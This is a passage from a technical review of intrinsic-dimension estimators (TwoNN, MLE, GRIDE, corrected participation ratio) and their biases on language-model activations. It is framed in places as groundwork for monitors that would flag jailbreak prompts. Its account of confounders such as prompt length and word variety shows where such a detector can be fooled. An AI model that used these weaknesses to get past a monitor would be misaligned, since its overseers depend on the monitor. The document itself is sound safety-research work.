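Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux describe a more encouraging theorem by Kim and colleagues (2019). For well-behaved surfaces with bounded curvature, the best possible estimator's worst-case chance of getting the dimension wrong falls exponentially as the sample grows. But the theorem assumes that the points lie exactly on the surface, and it doesn't show that TwoNN or the MLE comes close to the best possible performance.

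Uneven density can distort the estimate even more than a small sample. In the table's last column, both estimators give about 6 for both the 10-dimensional and the 20-dimensional sphere. The effect depends on the shape. On a surface shaped like a 20-dimensional bell curve, TwoNN gave 16.2 with uneven sampling and 15.4 with even sampling. Still, the spheres show that changing where points cluster can shift the estimate by several dimensions while the surface stays the same, and there is no reason to expect a language model's activations to be spread evenly.

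### Noise

Noise moves points off the surface in every direction of the surrounding space. At distances smaller than this displacement, the cloud of points has as many dimensions as the space itself, just as the rolled sheet of paper is three-dimensional at scales smaller than its thickness.

Noise distorts the estimate severely in spaces with thousands of coordinates because tiny displacements add up. If every coordinate of every point receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the squared distance between two points grows by about 2Dσ², where D is the ambient dimension. This increase is nearly the same for every pair of points, so the ratios between distances move closer to 1 and the estimate rises.

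Even a little noise can raise the estimate. In the previous section's worked example, the five neighbours lay at distances from 1.0 to 1.4, and the MLE gave 5.0. In a space with 4,096 coordinates, noise of 0.01 per coordinate adds 0.82 to each squared distance. The distances then range from about 1.35 to 1.67, and the estimate rises to 7.6.

In the benchmark, with 2,000 points, noise raised the TwoNN estimate for the five-dimensional sphere from 4.97 to 7.77. The MLE rose less, from 4.92 to 6.22, because it also uses more distant neighbours. The most extreme case was a helix, a one-dimensional curve in three-dimensional space. TwoNN correctly gave 1.00 for the clean curve, but noise raised the estimate to 3.01, close to the dimension of the surrounding space.

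Noise makes TwoNN overestimate the dimension, and collecting more points, the usual advice for a doubtful estimate, makes this error worse. On the noisy five-dimensional sphere, TwoNN gave 6.99 with 500 points and 7.77 with 2,000. A larger sample brings the nearest neighbours closer, down to distances where noise dominates.

Noise can also hide the downward bias. On the noisy 20-dimensional sphere, TwoNN's estimate of 20.84 with 500 points was close to the true value only by accident, since it rose to 22.68 with 2,000 points. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux regard such apparent improvements as artefacts of the noise.

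Brain recordings contain measurement error, but a language model that processes the same text twice computes the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. Noise in an activation cloud therefore means small variation in many directions that the researcher considers irrelevant. The effects of punctuation, for example, might be noise to a researcher studying topic but not to one studying grammar, and the estimators cannot separate relevant variation from irrelevant variation.

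### Curvature

Small neighbourhoods on a smooth surface are almost flat, so curvature mainly affects large ones. Straight lines cut across bends, so points on a curved surface are closer together than they would be if the surface were flattened. A ball of radius r therefore contains more of them, which raises the estimate. But a surface that bends the same way in every direction, like a sphere, closes up on itself and has less area far from the ball's centre than a flat surface would, which lowers the estimate.

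A standard result in geometry combines the two. If points lie evenly on a d-dimensional surface, the number within a small distance r of a given point is proportional to

rᵈ·(1 + c·r²), with c = (2A − B) / (8(d + 2)).

A and B describe the bending. In a full set of perpendicular directions along the surface, each pair, including a direction paired with itself, has a vector that records how the surface bends away from flatness. A is the sum of the squared lengths of all these vectors. B is the squared length of the sum of only the vectors that pair a direction with itself. If c is positive, the count grows faster than rᵈ and the estimate is too high, and if c is negative, the estimate is too low.

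The estimate errs in opposite directions on two six-dimensional shapes, the sphere S⁶ and SO(4). S⁶ is the six-dimensional version of an ordinary sphere. With a radius of 1, it bends towards its centre with strength 1 in each of its six directions. This gives A = 6 and B = 36, so c is −3/8. SO(4) is the set of all rotations of four-dimensional space. Each rotation is a table of 16 numbers, so SO(4) is a surface in 16-dimensional space. Its bends point in partly different directions and reinforce each other less. This gives A = 6 and B = 9, so c is +3/64.

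Every point of SO(4) lies at a distance of 2 from the origin, so that distance can serve as its radius in a comparison with S⁶. When a neighbourhood's radius is half that of the shape, the growth rate that the estimators approximate is 5.8 on S⁶ and 6.1 on SO(4). When the two radii are equal, the growth rates are 5.1 and 6.6. Estimates for two noiseless clouds of the same dimension can therefore differ by 1.5 because the clouds curve differently.

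The distortion from curvature depends on how much the surface bends across a single neighbourhood, which varies with k and with how densely the points cover the surface, rather than on the amount of curvature alone. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux varied the radius of a five-dimensional sphere from 0.01 to 100 and saw almost no change in any of the eight estimators, because a neighbourhood of 100 out of 1,000 points covers the same share of a sphere whatever its size.

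Their results for a rolled sheet, which is two-dimensional, show this. With 500 points, Farahmand's two-distance estimator and local PCA, which applies principal component analysis within each neighbourhood, both gave almost exactly 3, evidently because their neighbourhoods included points from other turns of the roll. With 2,000 points, both gave approximately 2. TwoNN, which uses only each point's two nearest neighbours, gave 1.97 with either sample. In another test, the surface was three-dimensional but curved through six dimensions. With 500 points, the MLE gave 3.36, local PCA gave 5.83 and TwoNN gave 3.05.

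A sample's dimension cannot be determined without some limit on curvature. Binnie and colleagues explain that a single winding curve can pass through any finite set of points, so every sample is compatible with a dimension of 1. Choosing a higher dimension means assuming that the true surface does not wind that sharply.

### The noise-curvature dilemma

When k, the number of neighbours, is small, the estimator may measure mainly noise. Raising k reduces that error but takes in more of the surface's bends, a conflict that Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux call the "noise curvature dilemma". A good value of k exists only if the noise is much smaller than the distance over which the surface bends, and if enough points lie between these two scales.

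To demonstrate the conflict, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux added the same noise to a large and a small sphere. The estimates deteriorated faster for the small sphere, which curves more. But the experiment does not fully isolate curvature, because for an estimator that uses only ratios of distances, shrinking the sphere under constant noise is the same as keeping its size and increasing the noise. The result shows that the ratio of noise to radius matters, which is the first of the two conditions for a good k.

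In high dimensions, changing k hardly changes the scale. In d dimensions, the distance to the k-th neighbour grows like k^(1/d). On a two-dimensional sheet, the 1,000th neighbour is about 32 times as far away as the first. In ten dimensions it is twice as far, and in 40 dimensions 19 percent farther. If noise dominates the distance to the first neighbour in 40 dimensions, it will still have a large effect on the distance to the 1,000th. If the first neighbour is also far enough away for curvature to matter, every choice of k suffers from both errors.

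This weakens a common reliability test, which looks for a range of k over which the estimate stays constant. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux use such a rule to set k in their comparisons. They compute the estimate for a series of values of k and pick the three consecutive values whose estimates agree best, or average over the whole series if no group of three stands out. On their five-dimensional sphere with 1,000 points, most estimators stabilised between 20 and 50 neighbours. But a stable estimate in 40 dimensions might only mean that the neighbourhoods all had almost the same radius.

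Some researchers have responded by estimating an "effective dimension" instead of the true dimension. This is the number of coordinates that describes the data adequately at a chosen scale. However, it has no standard definition, and two scores are comparable only if they refer to the same scale.

Another response is to model the curvature, as curvature-adjusted PCA does by replacing the flat approximation of each neighbourhood with a curved one. It was among the best of the eight estimators on the clean artificial shapes but did badly on real data. One dataset contains 698 pictures of a sculpted face, each with 4,096 pixels, the same as the number of coordinates in a Llama 3 8B activation. Only the camera position and the lighting vary, so researchers believe the dimension is 3. Curvature-adjusted PCA gave 25.7, while TwoNN gave 3.5 and the MLE 4.3. For images of the handwritten digit 1,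 with a presumed dimension between 8 and 11, curvature-adjusted PCA gave 84.7. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux think that many small variances add up in spaces with so many coordinates and inflate the method's estimate.

TwoNN was also unreliable on real data. It gave 13.0 for images of handwritten 1s, which is above the presumed range, and 9.1 for recordings of spoken letters, which is below the presumed range of 16 to 22. The presumed values are uncertain, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than those on artificial shapes.

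### The Gaussian-kernel estimator

Nearest-neighbour methods and simple counting methods treat each point as either inside the neighbourhood or outside it. A Gaussian kernel instead gives each point a weight that fades gradually with distance. This way of estimating dimension dates from 2008. *Concentration Bounds for Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Using Gaussian Kernels* (Andersson, 2025) adds guarantees for finite samples and a new rule for choosing the scale.

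The weight of a point at distance r is exp(−r²/t), where the bandwidth t sets the scale. Let S(t) be the average weight of all points as seen from a point x. On a flat surface with even density, S(t) grows like t to the power d/2, so doubling t multiplies it by 2 to the power d/2. Solving for d gives

d̂ = 2·[log S(2t) − log S(t)] / log 2.

Andersson proves that the estimate is reliable only to within about 1/√(n·P), where n is the number of points and P is the expected weight of one point at bandwidth 2t. When n·P, the expected total weight, is large, the chance of a bigger error falls exponentially. A second theorem shows that no sample of this size can reliably give a much more precise estimate at this bandwidth.

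These guarantees hold only if the bandwidth t is below a threshold that depends on the curvature, the unevenness of the density and the dimension itself, all of which a user would have to know or estimate. The guarantees are also very cautious. In a test on a three-dimensional ball of radius 1, the threshold was 0.000585 and Andersson used a bandwidth of 0.000555. At that bandwidth, 1,000 points have a total expected weight of only 0.05, and reducing the standard error to half a dimension would take about 180,000 points, even though the ball is flat. Wider bandwidths need far fewer points, but the guarantees no longer apply.

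An earlier rule for choosing the bandwidth plots log S(t) against log t and picks the bandwidth where the slope is steepest, which can give slightly too high a dimension. Andersson's rule picks one where the slope is both steep and steady. It divides the slope by the size of its rate of change plus a small constant, which prevents division by zero, and chooses the bandwidth that maximises the result. This requires a smooth kernel, whose derivatives have exact formulas, whereas a simple count of neighbours jumps whenever a new point enters.

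Andersson tested the rule on a ball, a sphere, a rolled sheet and a torus with two to four dimensions, using up to 10,000 points and noise with a standard deviation between 0 and 0.5. No method was best in every test, but the new rule was the most robust overall, especially with noise. A further comparison on standard benchmark shapes used 10,000 points without noise and excluded high-dimensional shapes because volume-based estimators do not perform well on them. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how the rule would perform on last-token clouds with estimates near 40, or on prompts of a few hundred tokens.

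The kernel estimate still involves a trade-off between noise and curvature. If noise adds the same amount a to every squared distance, the estimate rises by a / (t·log 2). A wider bandwidth reduces this error but increases the error from curvature, just as a larger k does.

### The corrected participation ratio

The participation ratio needs no neighbourhood scale, but it depends strongly on sample size. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that for P inputs and Q measured units (the neurons in a brain recording, or the coordinates of an activation) the usual estimate is approximately

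1/PR(estimated) = 1/PR(true) + 1/P + 1/Q.

The formula assumes that the true ratio, P and Q are all large, and that activations have similar lengths. When researchers can read every coordinate, as in a language model, they can treat the coordinates as the complete set and drop the 1/Q term. For a true ratio of 50, the formula then gives an estimate of 14 with 20 inputs, 33 with 100 and 48 with 1,000. This error has a simple formula and can be corrected directly, unlike the bias of TwoNN.

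The remedy follows from writing the ratio in terms of pairs of activations. For activations with an average of zero, the ratio equals the square of their mean squared length, divided by the mean of (x·y)² over pairs x and y. The usual estimate includes pairs in which x and y are the same activation. An activation always lines up perfectly with itself, so these pairs make the denominator too large and the ratio too small. Chun and colleagues average only over pairs of different activations. Subtracting the average activation causes further overlaps, which they remove in the same way, so the full method needs at least four inputs. Dividing one estimate by another leaves a small bias, which they show is usually negligible.

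The corrected estimate was first tested on artificial data with a true dimension of 50 and added noise. One test fixed the number of units at 100 and varied the number of inputs, and another fixed the number of inputs at 200 and varied the units. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 across wide ranges of both, while the usual estimate was heavily biased.

The language model test used 483 sentences in each of nine languages. For each sentence, it took the last token's activation from a Llama 3 base model, which has 4,096 coordinates. When the estimates were repeated on smaller and smaller subsets of the sentences, the corrected estimate barely changed, while the usual one depended strongly on the subset's size. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the usual estimate was much too low at every layer. It preserved the overall pattern, a rise towards the middle layers followed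 by a fall, but hid some of the finer differences between layers.

The test shows that the corrected estimate is stable, but it cannot show that the estimate is accurate, because nobody knows the true participation ratio of these activations. Stability still helps a monitor that has to compare inputs of different sizes. However, the correction assumes independent inputs, which may be nearly true of separate sentences but is not true of the tokens in a single prompt. Leaving out the pairs that match a token with itself does not remove the dependence between neighbouring tokens, and the experiment did not test token clouds.

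Even a corrected ratio can differ from the intrinsic dimension, as it does for a circle. Chun and colleagues therefore propose a local version, which computes the corrected ratio within a small ball around each point and averages the results. On noisy, curved artificial data, the local estimate approached the true dimension as the balls shrank to the minimum of four points, while TwoNN's estimate was much too high.

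This result depends partly on a noise correction that is hard to apply to language models. The correction needs two recordings of the same inputs with independent noise, so that multiplying one by the other cancels the noise on average. That works for brain recordings, but running a prompt through a model twice gives the same activations, with no independent noise to cancel. Two paraphrases of a prompt could serve as the two recordings, but every difference between them, including word choice, would then count as noise.

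## Whether transformer activations have a dimension to recover

Better estimators and larger samples help only if the activations have a dimension to estimate. Schulte and Rügamer give two arguments that the published estimates are not the true dimensions of neural activations. One concerns how dimension can change from layer to layer, and the other relies on a language model's vocabulary being finite.

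### The monotonicity argument

The layer-to-layer argument has three premises:

1. Every layer of a network is a Lipschitz map.
2. A Lipschitz map cannot raise the pointwise dimension.
3. Estimates of the dimension rise in the early layers of trained networks.

A map f is Lipschitz if it never stretches the distance between two points by more than some constant factor L, so that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for all x and y. Linear layers, the usual activation functions, residual additions and normalisation layers are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. Standard self-attention, the operation that mixes information between tokens, is Lipschitz only when its inputs are bounded. This is a mild restriction, because many language models normalise each vector just before attention.

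Schulte and Rügamer also exclude top-k gating, which mixture-of-experts models use to send each token to a few of many sub-networks. Gating makes the output jump when a small change in the input switches the sub-network. But the proof only uses the map's behaviour very close to each point, so it should still hold unless activations have a positive probability of lying exactly on a boundary where the sub-network switches.

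To prove the second premise, let x be an activation before the layer and y = f(x) the activation after it, and let μ and ν be the probability distributions before and after. Every point within distance ρ of x ends up within distance Lρ of y. The ball around y therefore holds at least as much probability as the ball around x:

ν(B(y, Lρ)) ≥ μ(B(x, ρ)).

Now take logarithms and divide by log(Lρ). This number is negative for small ρ, so the inequality reverses:

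log ν(B(y, Lρ)) / log(Lρ) ≤ log μ(B(x, ρ)) / (log L + log ρ).

As ρ goes to zero, log ρ goes to minus infinity and log L becomes negligible by comparison. The left side becomes the dimension at y and the right side the dimension at x, so the dimension cannot rise. It can fall, as when a layer flattens a sheet into a line. If the layer also has a Lipschitz inverse, the dimension stays exactly the same, and any change in the estimate is an error.

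To test the third premise, Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B and applied GRIDE to the last-token activations. The estimates rose, especially in the early layers. TwoNN estimates for several image networks also rose. A mixture of surfaces with different dimensions would not explain this, because pointwise dimension is local and the theorem applies to each surface separately. The image-network estimates also rose when all the images came from a single category.

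A consistent bias does not explain the rise either, because an estimator that always returned half the true dimension would still produce a curve that never rises. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimated patterns are "not at all indicative" of the underlying dimension.

### Dimension at a finite distance

The theorem concerns the limit as the radius goes to zero, but in high dimensions even the nearest neighbours are far away, and at such distances a Lipschitz map can raise the apparent dimension. Suppose 1,000 points lie at random on a ribbon one metre long and a hundredth of a millimetre wide. Neighbouring points are about a millimetre apart, roughly 100 times the ribbon's width, so TwoNN gives a dimension of about one. If a layer stretches the width 100,000 times, the ribbon becomes a square and TwoNN gives about two. The exact dimension is two before and after, as the theorem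 requires, but the rise in the estimate correctly reflects how the spread of the points changes at the scale of the distances between neighbours.

A network could do something similar by amplifying directions in which its early activations barely vary. Rising estimates therefore contradict the theorem only if they are meant as exact dimensions, and they may be right as estimates of an effective dimension at a finite scale.

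The theorem also compares different layers, whereas a monitor would compare different prompts at the same layer. Within one layer, a higher estimate could still go with a higher dimension. But the usual defence of biased estimates is that the bias cancels in comparisons, and the theorem undermines it. If the gap between the estimate and the exact dimension changes from layer to layer, it may also differ between harmful and harmless prompts.

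### The last token and the rest of the prompt

The argument has a further gap for language models. Two prompts that both end in "bank" start with the same last-token vector, but their vectors soon differ because each layer also draws on the earlier tokens. A function of the last-token vector alone could not produce this difference, since it gives only one output for each input.

The theorem therefore applies to a layer's full state, the vectors of all tokens together. Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge the dependence on earlier tokens, but none of their proofs rules out a rise in the dimension of the last-token vector alone.

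The dimension of the last-token cloud can rise from one layer to the next. For example, in prompts of two tokens, the first token's vector might vary along a line with coordinate a, and the second token's vector might vary independently along a line with coordinate b. The last-token cloud then consists of points (b, 0) and has one dimension. If a layer copies a into the second coordinate, the points become (b, a) and the cloud has two dimensions. The full state has two dimensions before and after, so the theorem still holds for it.

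The theorem implies an upper limit on the dimension of the last-token cloud. Selecting the last token from the full state is a Lipschitz map, so the cloud cannot have a higher dimension than the complete input. With 20 or more tokens per prompt, this limit is probably too loose to rule out any published estimate.

Token clouds have the same problem, because two occurrences of a word in a prompt start with the same vector and end up with different ones. But in convolutional image networks, each point in the cloud is a layer's complete response to one image, so the theorem applies directly, and the contradiction is much better established than it is for language models.

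### Countably many prompts

Schulte and Rügamer's other argument avoids this gap. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so there are finitely many prompts of each length. The set of all possible prompts is therefore countable, meaning they can be listed one after another. The model computes one activation for each layer and position in a prompt, so the possible activations at a layer are countable too.

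Each activation that can occur has some positive probability c. Any ball around it contains the activation itself, so the ball has probability at least c, however small its radius r. The ratio in the definition of pointwise dimension is then at most log c / log r, which goes to zero as r does. The pointwise dimension is therefore zero at every layer and every position in the prompt.

The proof is sound, but it also makes the monotonicity argument trivial for language models. If the dimension is zero at every layer, the theorem reduces to 0 ≤ 0, and every positive estimate is wrong, whether the estimates rise or fall across layers. The theorem is informative only if one treats the activations as samples from some continuous surface.

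Schulte and Rügamer do not extend the zero-dimension result to images. They regard pixels as a technical approximation to continuous light, whereas there is no smooth path from one word to another. But a set of separate points can have a useful dimension at larger distances. A newspaper photograph consists of separate dots, yet it is two-dimensional at distances well above their spacing. Clouds of activations could be similar, since the proof rules out a positive dimension only in the limit of small distances.

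### What drives the estimates

To find out why the estimates rise, Schulte and Rügamer measured the average distances from each last-token activation to its neighbours, from the nearest to the 64th. These distances grew from layer to layer. In the early layers, near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts, so the ratios between their distances moved towards 1. Ratios closer to 1 give a higher estimate, which is why adding 1 to every distance raised the MLE from 5 to 9. In later layers, the far neighbours moved away slightly faster than the near ones, and the estimates fell a little.

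They then tested several explanations for the growing distances. The ambient dimension cannot explain them, because it is 4,096 at every layer of these models. The angles between activations cannot explain them either, since the average cosine similarity hardly changed across layers, staying around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia. However, the lengths of the activations grew in much the same pattern as the neighbour distances.

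Doubling the length of every activation would leave all the distance ratios unchanged, so growing length alone cannot explain the rising estimates. The activations must spread out in a way that adds similar amounts to near and far distances. This would happen if each activation gained new components that differed from prompt to prompt in many directions. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the model does something like this when it adds each prompt's context to the last token. If so, the rise reflects a real change in geometry, even though it is not a rise in exact dimension.

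In the convolutional image networks, activations mostly became shorter with depth, yet near and far distances still grew and shrank by similar amounts. Expansion is therefore not a general explanation, although ratios moving towards 1 may be.

### The entropy explanation

Neighbour distances alone do not show whether activations spread out in a few directions or in many. For this, Schulte and Rügamer used the von Neumann entropy, which depends on the same variances as the participation ratio. After centring the activations, let pᵢ be the share of the total variance that lies along the i-th principal direction. The entropy is

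S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

If m directions share the variance equally, S equals log m, so exp(S) acts as a count of directions. It gives more weight to small variances than the participation ratio does. For a cloud with a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of 100 others, exp(S) is 20, while the participation ratio is just under 4.

In all three language models, the entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much like the GRIDE estimates. Schulte and Rügamer found a similar match in convolutional networks and vision transformers. They therefore propose that the estimates reflect how widely the variance is spread over linear directions. Unlike exact dimension, this spread can grow under a Lipschitz map. For example, when the ribbon becomes a square, the entropy rises from almost zero to log 2.

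The match suggests a connection, but the evidence is only that two curves have similar shapes. Any quantity that rises and then falls with depth would produce a similar curve, and the experiments did not change the entropy while holding neighbour distances fixed. The two quantities can also disagree. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but the entropy, like the participation ratio, counts two directions for it. Schulte and Rügamer leave a formal account of the connection to future work.

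If the explanation is right, a monitor could compute the entropy directly, without choosing a neighbourhood scale. It would still have to correct for prompt length. After centring, n activations vary in at most n − 1 directions, so the entropy cannot exceed log(n − 1), and longer prompts can score higher.

### A minimal test for new estimators

As a minimal test for future estimators, Schulte and Rügamer propose checking that the estimate does not rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. The test rules out TwoNN, the MLE and GRIDE as estimators of exact dimension. Passing it would not prove an estimator accurate, since one that always returned the same number would also pass.

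A more elaborate estimator also fails. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) adapts an existing method called DANCo, which measures both the distances from a point to its neighbours and the angles between the directions to them. DANCo then simulates samples of the same size from balls of many different dimensions and picks the dimension that matches best. The simulated samples have equally few points, so much of the small-sample bias should cancel. On 24 artificial shapes without noise, DANCo had an average error of 6.3 percent, the lowest of ten estimators.

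Huang and colleagues applied their version to four convolutional networks, using 500 images at a time. The estimates rose and then fell, as the TwoNN and MLE estimates did. The method corrects for sample size, so the rise is probably not just due to too few points. Huang and colleagues consider the early peak consistent with Schulte and Rügamer's explanation that distance ratios near 1 inflate the estimate.

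The size of the peak depended heavily on how the method used the angles. A variant that matches both the average angle and how tightly the angles cluster around it gave peaks of 17 to 37 dimensions, while one that ignores mismatches in the average angle gave peaks of 115 to 248. The median difference between the two variants ranged from 100 to 214 dimensions across networks.

Simulated data shows how such a gap can arise. Huang and colleagues generated points with a true dimension of 70 and varied their lengths by multiplying each by a random factor. With DANCo's own distance measure, the variant that matches the average angle estimated the dimension at 22.8, and the variant that ignores it estimated 66.7. This favours ignoring the average angle when lengths vary, but it doesn't show that 248 is right for the network activations, because their true dimension is unknown.

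Schulte and Rügamer's test suits convolutional networks better than last-token clouds, because the true dimension of a last-token cloud can rise and an accurate estimator could then fail the test. An estimator of effective dimension could fail it on convolutional networks or transformers and still describe the data correctly at the scale it measures.

### Robinson and colleagues' manifold test

*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) instead tests directly whether the points look like a sample from a manifold. The points are the fixed starting vectors of all tokens in four models: GPT-2, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Llemma 7B, a model for mathematics.

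For each token, the study counted how many other tokens lay within a given radius and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius. If the tokens lie on a manifold without an edge, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the manifold's dimension, as long as the radius is small compared with the surface's bends. A significant change in slope is therefore evidence that the tokens don't lie on such a manifold.

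They also tested a looser kind of structure called a fibre bundle, which can have different dimensions at small and large distances. In a narrow strip, for example, the count grows like r² at distances below the strip's width and like r at larger distances. In a fibre bundle the slope can only fall as the radius grows, so a significant rise is evidence against one. The slope would rise around a point on a thread sewn to a sheet once the radius was large enough to include part of the sheet.

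Robinson and colleagues rejected a hypothesis at a token if the p-value, the probability of a change in slope that large arising by chance, was below 0.001.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected | Median dimension, smaller radii | Median dimension, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
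| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

Many of the rejected tokens were word fragments or tokens that can only begin a word. Some, such as "affect" and "monitor", have several meanings or grammatical roles. Robinson and colleagues suggest that multiple meanings may cause some of the irregularities.

Chance could explain the number of rejections. About one token in a thousand failed the manifold test in each model, which is the rate a threshold of 0.001 would produce by chance. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing. If that correction covers only the several tests at each token, and not the tens of thousands of tokens, chance would produce about 50 rejections each for GPT-2 and Pythia and 32 each for the other two models. Even then, the smallest p-value in each model would be hard to attribute to chance, since one that small would appear in at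 most about 1 percent of such experiments.

The estimated dimensions are stronger evidence against a simple manifold. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but in Mistral the estimates for the middle half of the tokens ranged from 9 to 220 at smaller radii. The median estimate also fell from 48 at smaller radii to 6 at larger ones. In Llemma, the median at smaller radii equalled the ambient dimension, as it would if noise dominated at short distances. Noise in the estimates could account for some of this variation, but a single dimension would describe any of these sets of vectors poorly.

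A rejection still doesn't rule out a manifold, because the test is valid only up to a distance called the reach, which is small when a surface bends sharply or comes close to itself, as a rolled sheet does. Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than their estimate, the points could lie on a sharply curved manifold. A rejection also doesn't identify what structure the points have instead. A token that passes the test may still lie in an irregular region, so the tokens that passed, more than 99.8 percent in every model, are not evidence for a manifold.

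The test also covers only the starting vectors, before any layer has processed them. Robinson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a typical transformer carries the irregularities to its output. One condition is that the starting vectors lie within a manifold of sufficiently low dimension. Mistral and Pythia meet the conditions with the estimates from both smaller and larger radii, while GPT-2 and Llemma meet them only with those from larger radii. These results make irregular activations plausible, but the experiments did not measure the token clouds or last-token clouds that a monitor would use.

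### Evidence of regular structure

Viswanathan and colleagues tested the assumption of constant density on the activations. For each token in six prompts, they determined how many neighbours they could include before the density of points changed noticeably. In Llama, this number was typically about 20 across the layers. This supports the assumption for small neighbourhoods in long prompts, although 20 neighbours are only about 2 percent of the tokens in a 1,024-token prompt.

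Viswanathan and colleagues also used one prompt, a scientific text, to check the straight line that TwoNN predicts. The plot was roughly straight at every layer, so the ratios of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours behaved much as they would if the points had locally uniform density. But their main results come from GRIDE with the second and fourth neighbours, and the same plot for those neighbours was not straight. They concluded that this scale needs a more sophisticated test.

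The plot would bend even for ideal data, so the bend is not evidence against the estimator's assumptions. The chance that the ratio of the fourth neighbour's distance to the second's exceeds m is 3t² − 2t³, where t = m⁻ᵈ. The negative logarithm of this chance starts out flat and gradually approaches a line with slope 2d. A proper check would compare the observed ratios with this curve. Nobody has done this yet, so the estimator's assumptions remain unconfirmed at the scale used for the main results.

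The best evidence that the estimates capture something real is that they peak in the early to middle layers, where the information that can be read from the activations also changes. Cheng and colleagues found this peak in all five of their models and trained small classifiers on each layer's activations. Around the peak, the classifiers became worse at recovering superficial properties such as sentence length, while their accuracy on questions of grammar and meaning approached its maximum.

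Osman and colleagues found the central peak at six neighbourhood scales, from 16 to 512 neighbours. That alone is a weak test, since changing the number of neighbours barely changes the distances in high dimensions. But they also varied how many different words the texts ended on, which itself affects the estimate. The peak appeared whether a point's neighbours all ended on the same word or on different words. Osman and colleagues regard it as a genuine property of the model and describe the structure as "fractal-like". They attribute a second, sharper peak in the late layers to neighbourhoods that begin to mix different words.

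A reproducible peak shows that activations change in a regular way with depth, but it doesn't establish that their dimension peaks. The entropy peaks in the same region, and both curves could reflect the same spreading of variance. The experiments on untrained models and shuffled text don't separate the two explanations, because training and coherent text could affect the spread of variance as well as the dimension.

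### What to call the number

The published estimates are most accurately described as growth rates. An estimate of 10 means that, over the distances measured, the number of neighbours within a given distance of an activation grows about as fast as it would in an evenly filled ten-dimensional space. Ten coordinates may still not be enough to locate an activation.

"Effective dimension" is a reasonable short name if researchers state the kind of point cloud, the layer, the estimator and the neighbourhood scale. To justify the term "intrinsic dimension", they would have to show that the growth rate stays constant over a wide range of distances, not just a wide range of k. A single prompt can hardly provide that evidence, because the distances between its tokens cover too narrow a range.

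## What moves the estimate besides harmful intent

If every jailbreak in a test set is several hundred words long and every harmless prompt is a single question, a detector that measures only length will separate them perfectly. Length is a confounder here because it is correlated with harm in the test data and also changes the detector's output, so the detector appears to respond to harm. Several ordinary properties of text change neighbour-based estimates of intrinsic dimension, and each could differ between attacks and everyday prompts.

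### The number of different final words

Osman and colleagues compared the dimension of two last-token clouds, one from texts that end on a noun and another from texts that end on a preposition. With a neighbourhood scale of k = 128, nouns had the higher dimension at nearly every layer of Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba. But the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns, while the other contained only about 43 prepositions. When both samples had 25 words with 400 texts each, prepositions had the higher dimension.

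The main experiment isolated this effect by ending every passage on a noun. Osman and colleagues took four-sentence Wikipedia passages and cut each one off right after a chosen noun in the fourth sentence. Every sample had N = 10,000 passages, but the number of different final nouns, n, ranged from 1 to 10,000 in eleven steps, so each noun ended m = N/n passages. They estimated the dimension with GRIDE at six scales and tested eight models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

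Estimates were low for samples with few nouns and high for samples with many, with a jump in between. Adding nouns lowered the estimate below the jump and raised it above the jump, until it levelled off.

The location of the jump can be predicted by counting neighbours, assuming that activations of the same word in different contexts lie closer to one another than to activations of other words. For each passage, m − 1 others end on the same noun, and GRIDE compares the distances to the (k/2)th and kth neighbours.

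- If k is smaller than m, both neighbours can end on the same noun as the passage itself. The estimate then describes how one word's activation varies with context, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime.
- If k is at least m but k/2 is smaller than m, the farther neighbour must end on a different noun, while the nearer one can still share it.
- If k/2 is at least m, both neighbours must end on different nouns. In this global regime, the estimate describes how the nouns lie relative to one another.

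The transition therefore begins at m = k, or n = N/k, which is 100 nouns for 10,000 passages and k = 100. Each passage then shares its final noun with 99 others, so its 100th neighbour must end on a different noun. At 200 nouns, each passage shares its noun with only 49 others, so even its 50th neighbour must end on a different noun and the transition is complete. Clouds with 50 and 500 nouns would give estimates of different things, even with the same N and k.

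The formula has no adjustable parameters, and it predicted the transition at every scale. When Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates against k/m, the curves for all six scales nearly overlapped, with some scatter in the final layer. The transition also appeared at the predicted point with the MLE, in all eight models, and with a mixture of nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and names.

Counting shows that a passage's distant neighbours must end on other words, but not that its near neighbours end on the same word. To check the near neighbours, Osman and colleagues computed the same-word fraction, the share of a passage's nearest m − 1 neighbours that end on the same noun. This fraction would be 1 with perfect clustering and about 1/n with none. It was close to 1 in the early and middle layers. In the last layers it fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for samples with many nouns, so neighbourhoods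 there mix words even before the predicted transition. Anyone comparing two last-token clouds can run the same check first.

The formula also helps explain the reversal between nouns and prepositions. At k = 128, the transition between the local and global regimes begins at 78 words. The first comparison therefore compared prepositions in the local regime, at least on average, with nouns in the global regime. In the matched comparison, both classes were in the local regime, so the result concerns how much a single word's activation varies with context. It does not show which class has the higher estimate in the global regime, because a test at that scale would need more than 150 different prepositions.

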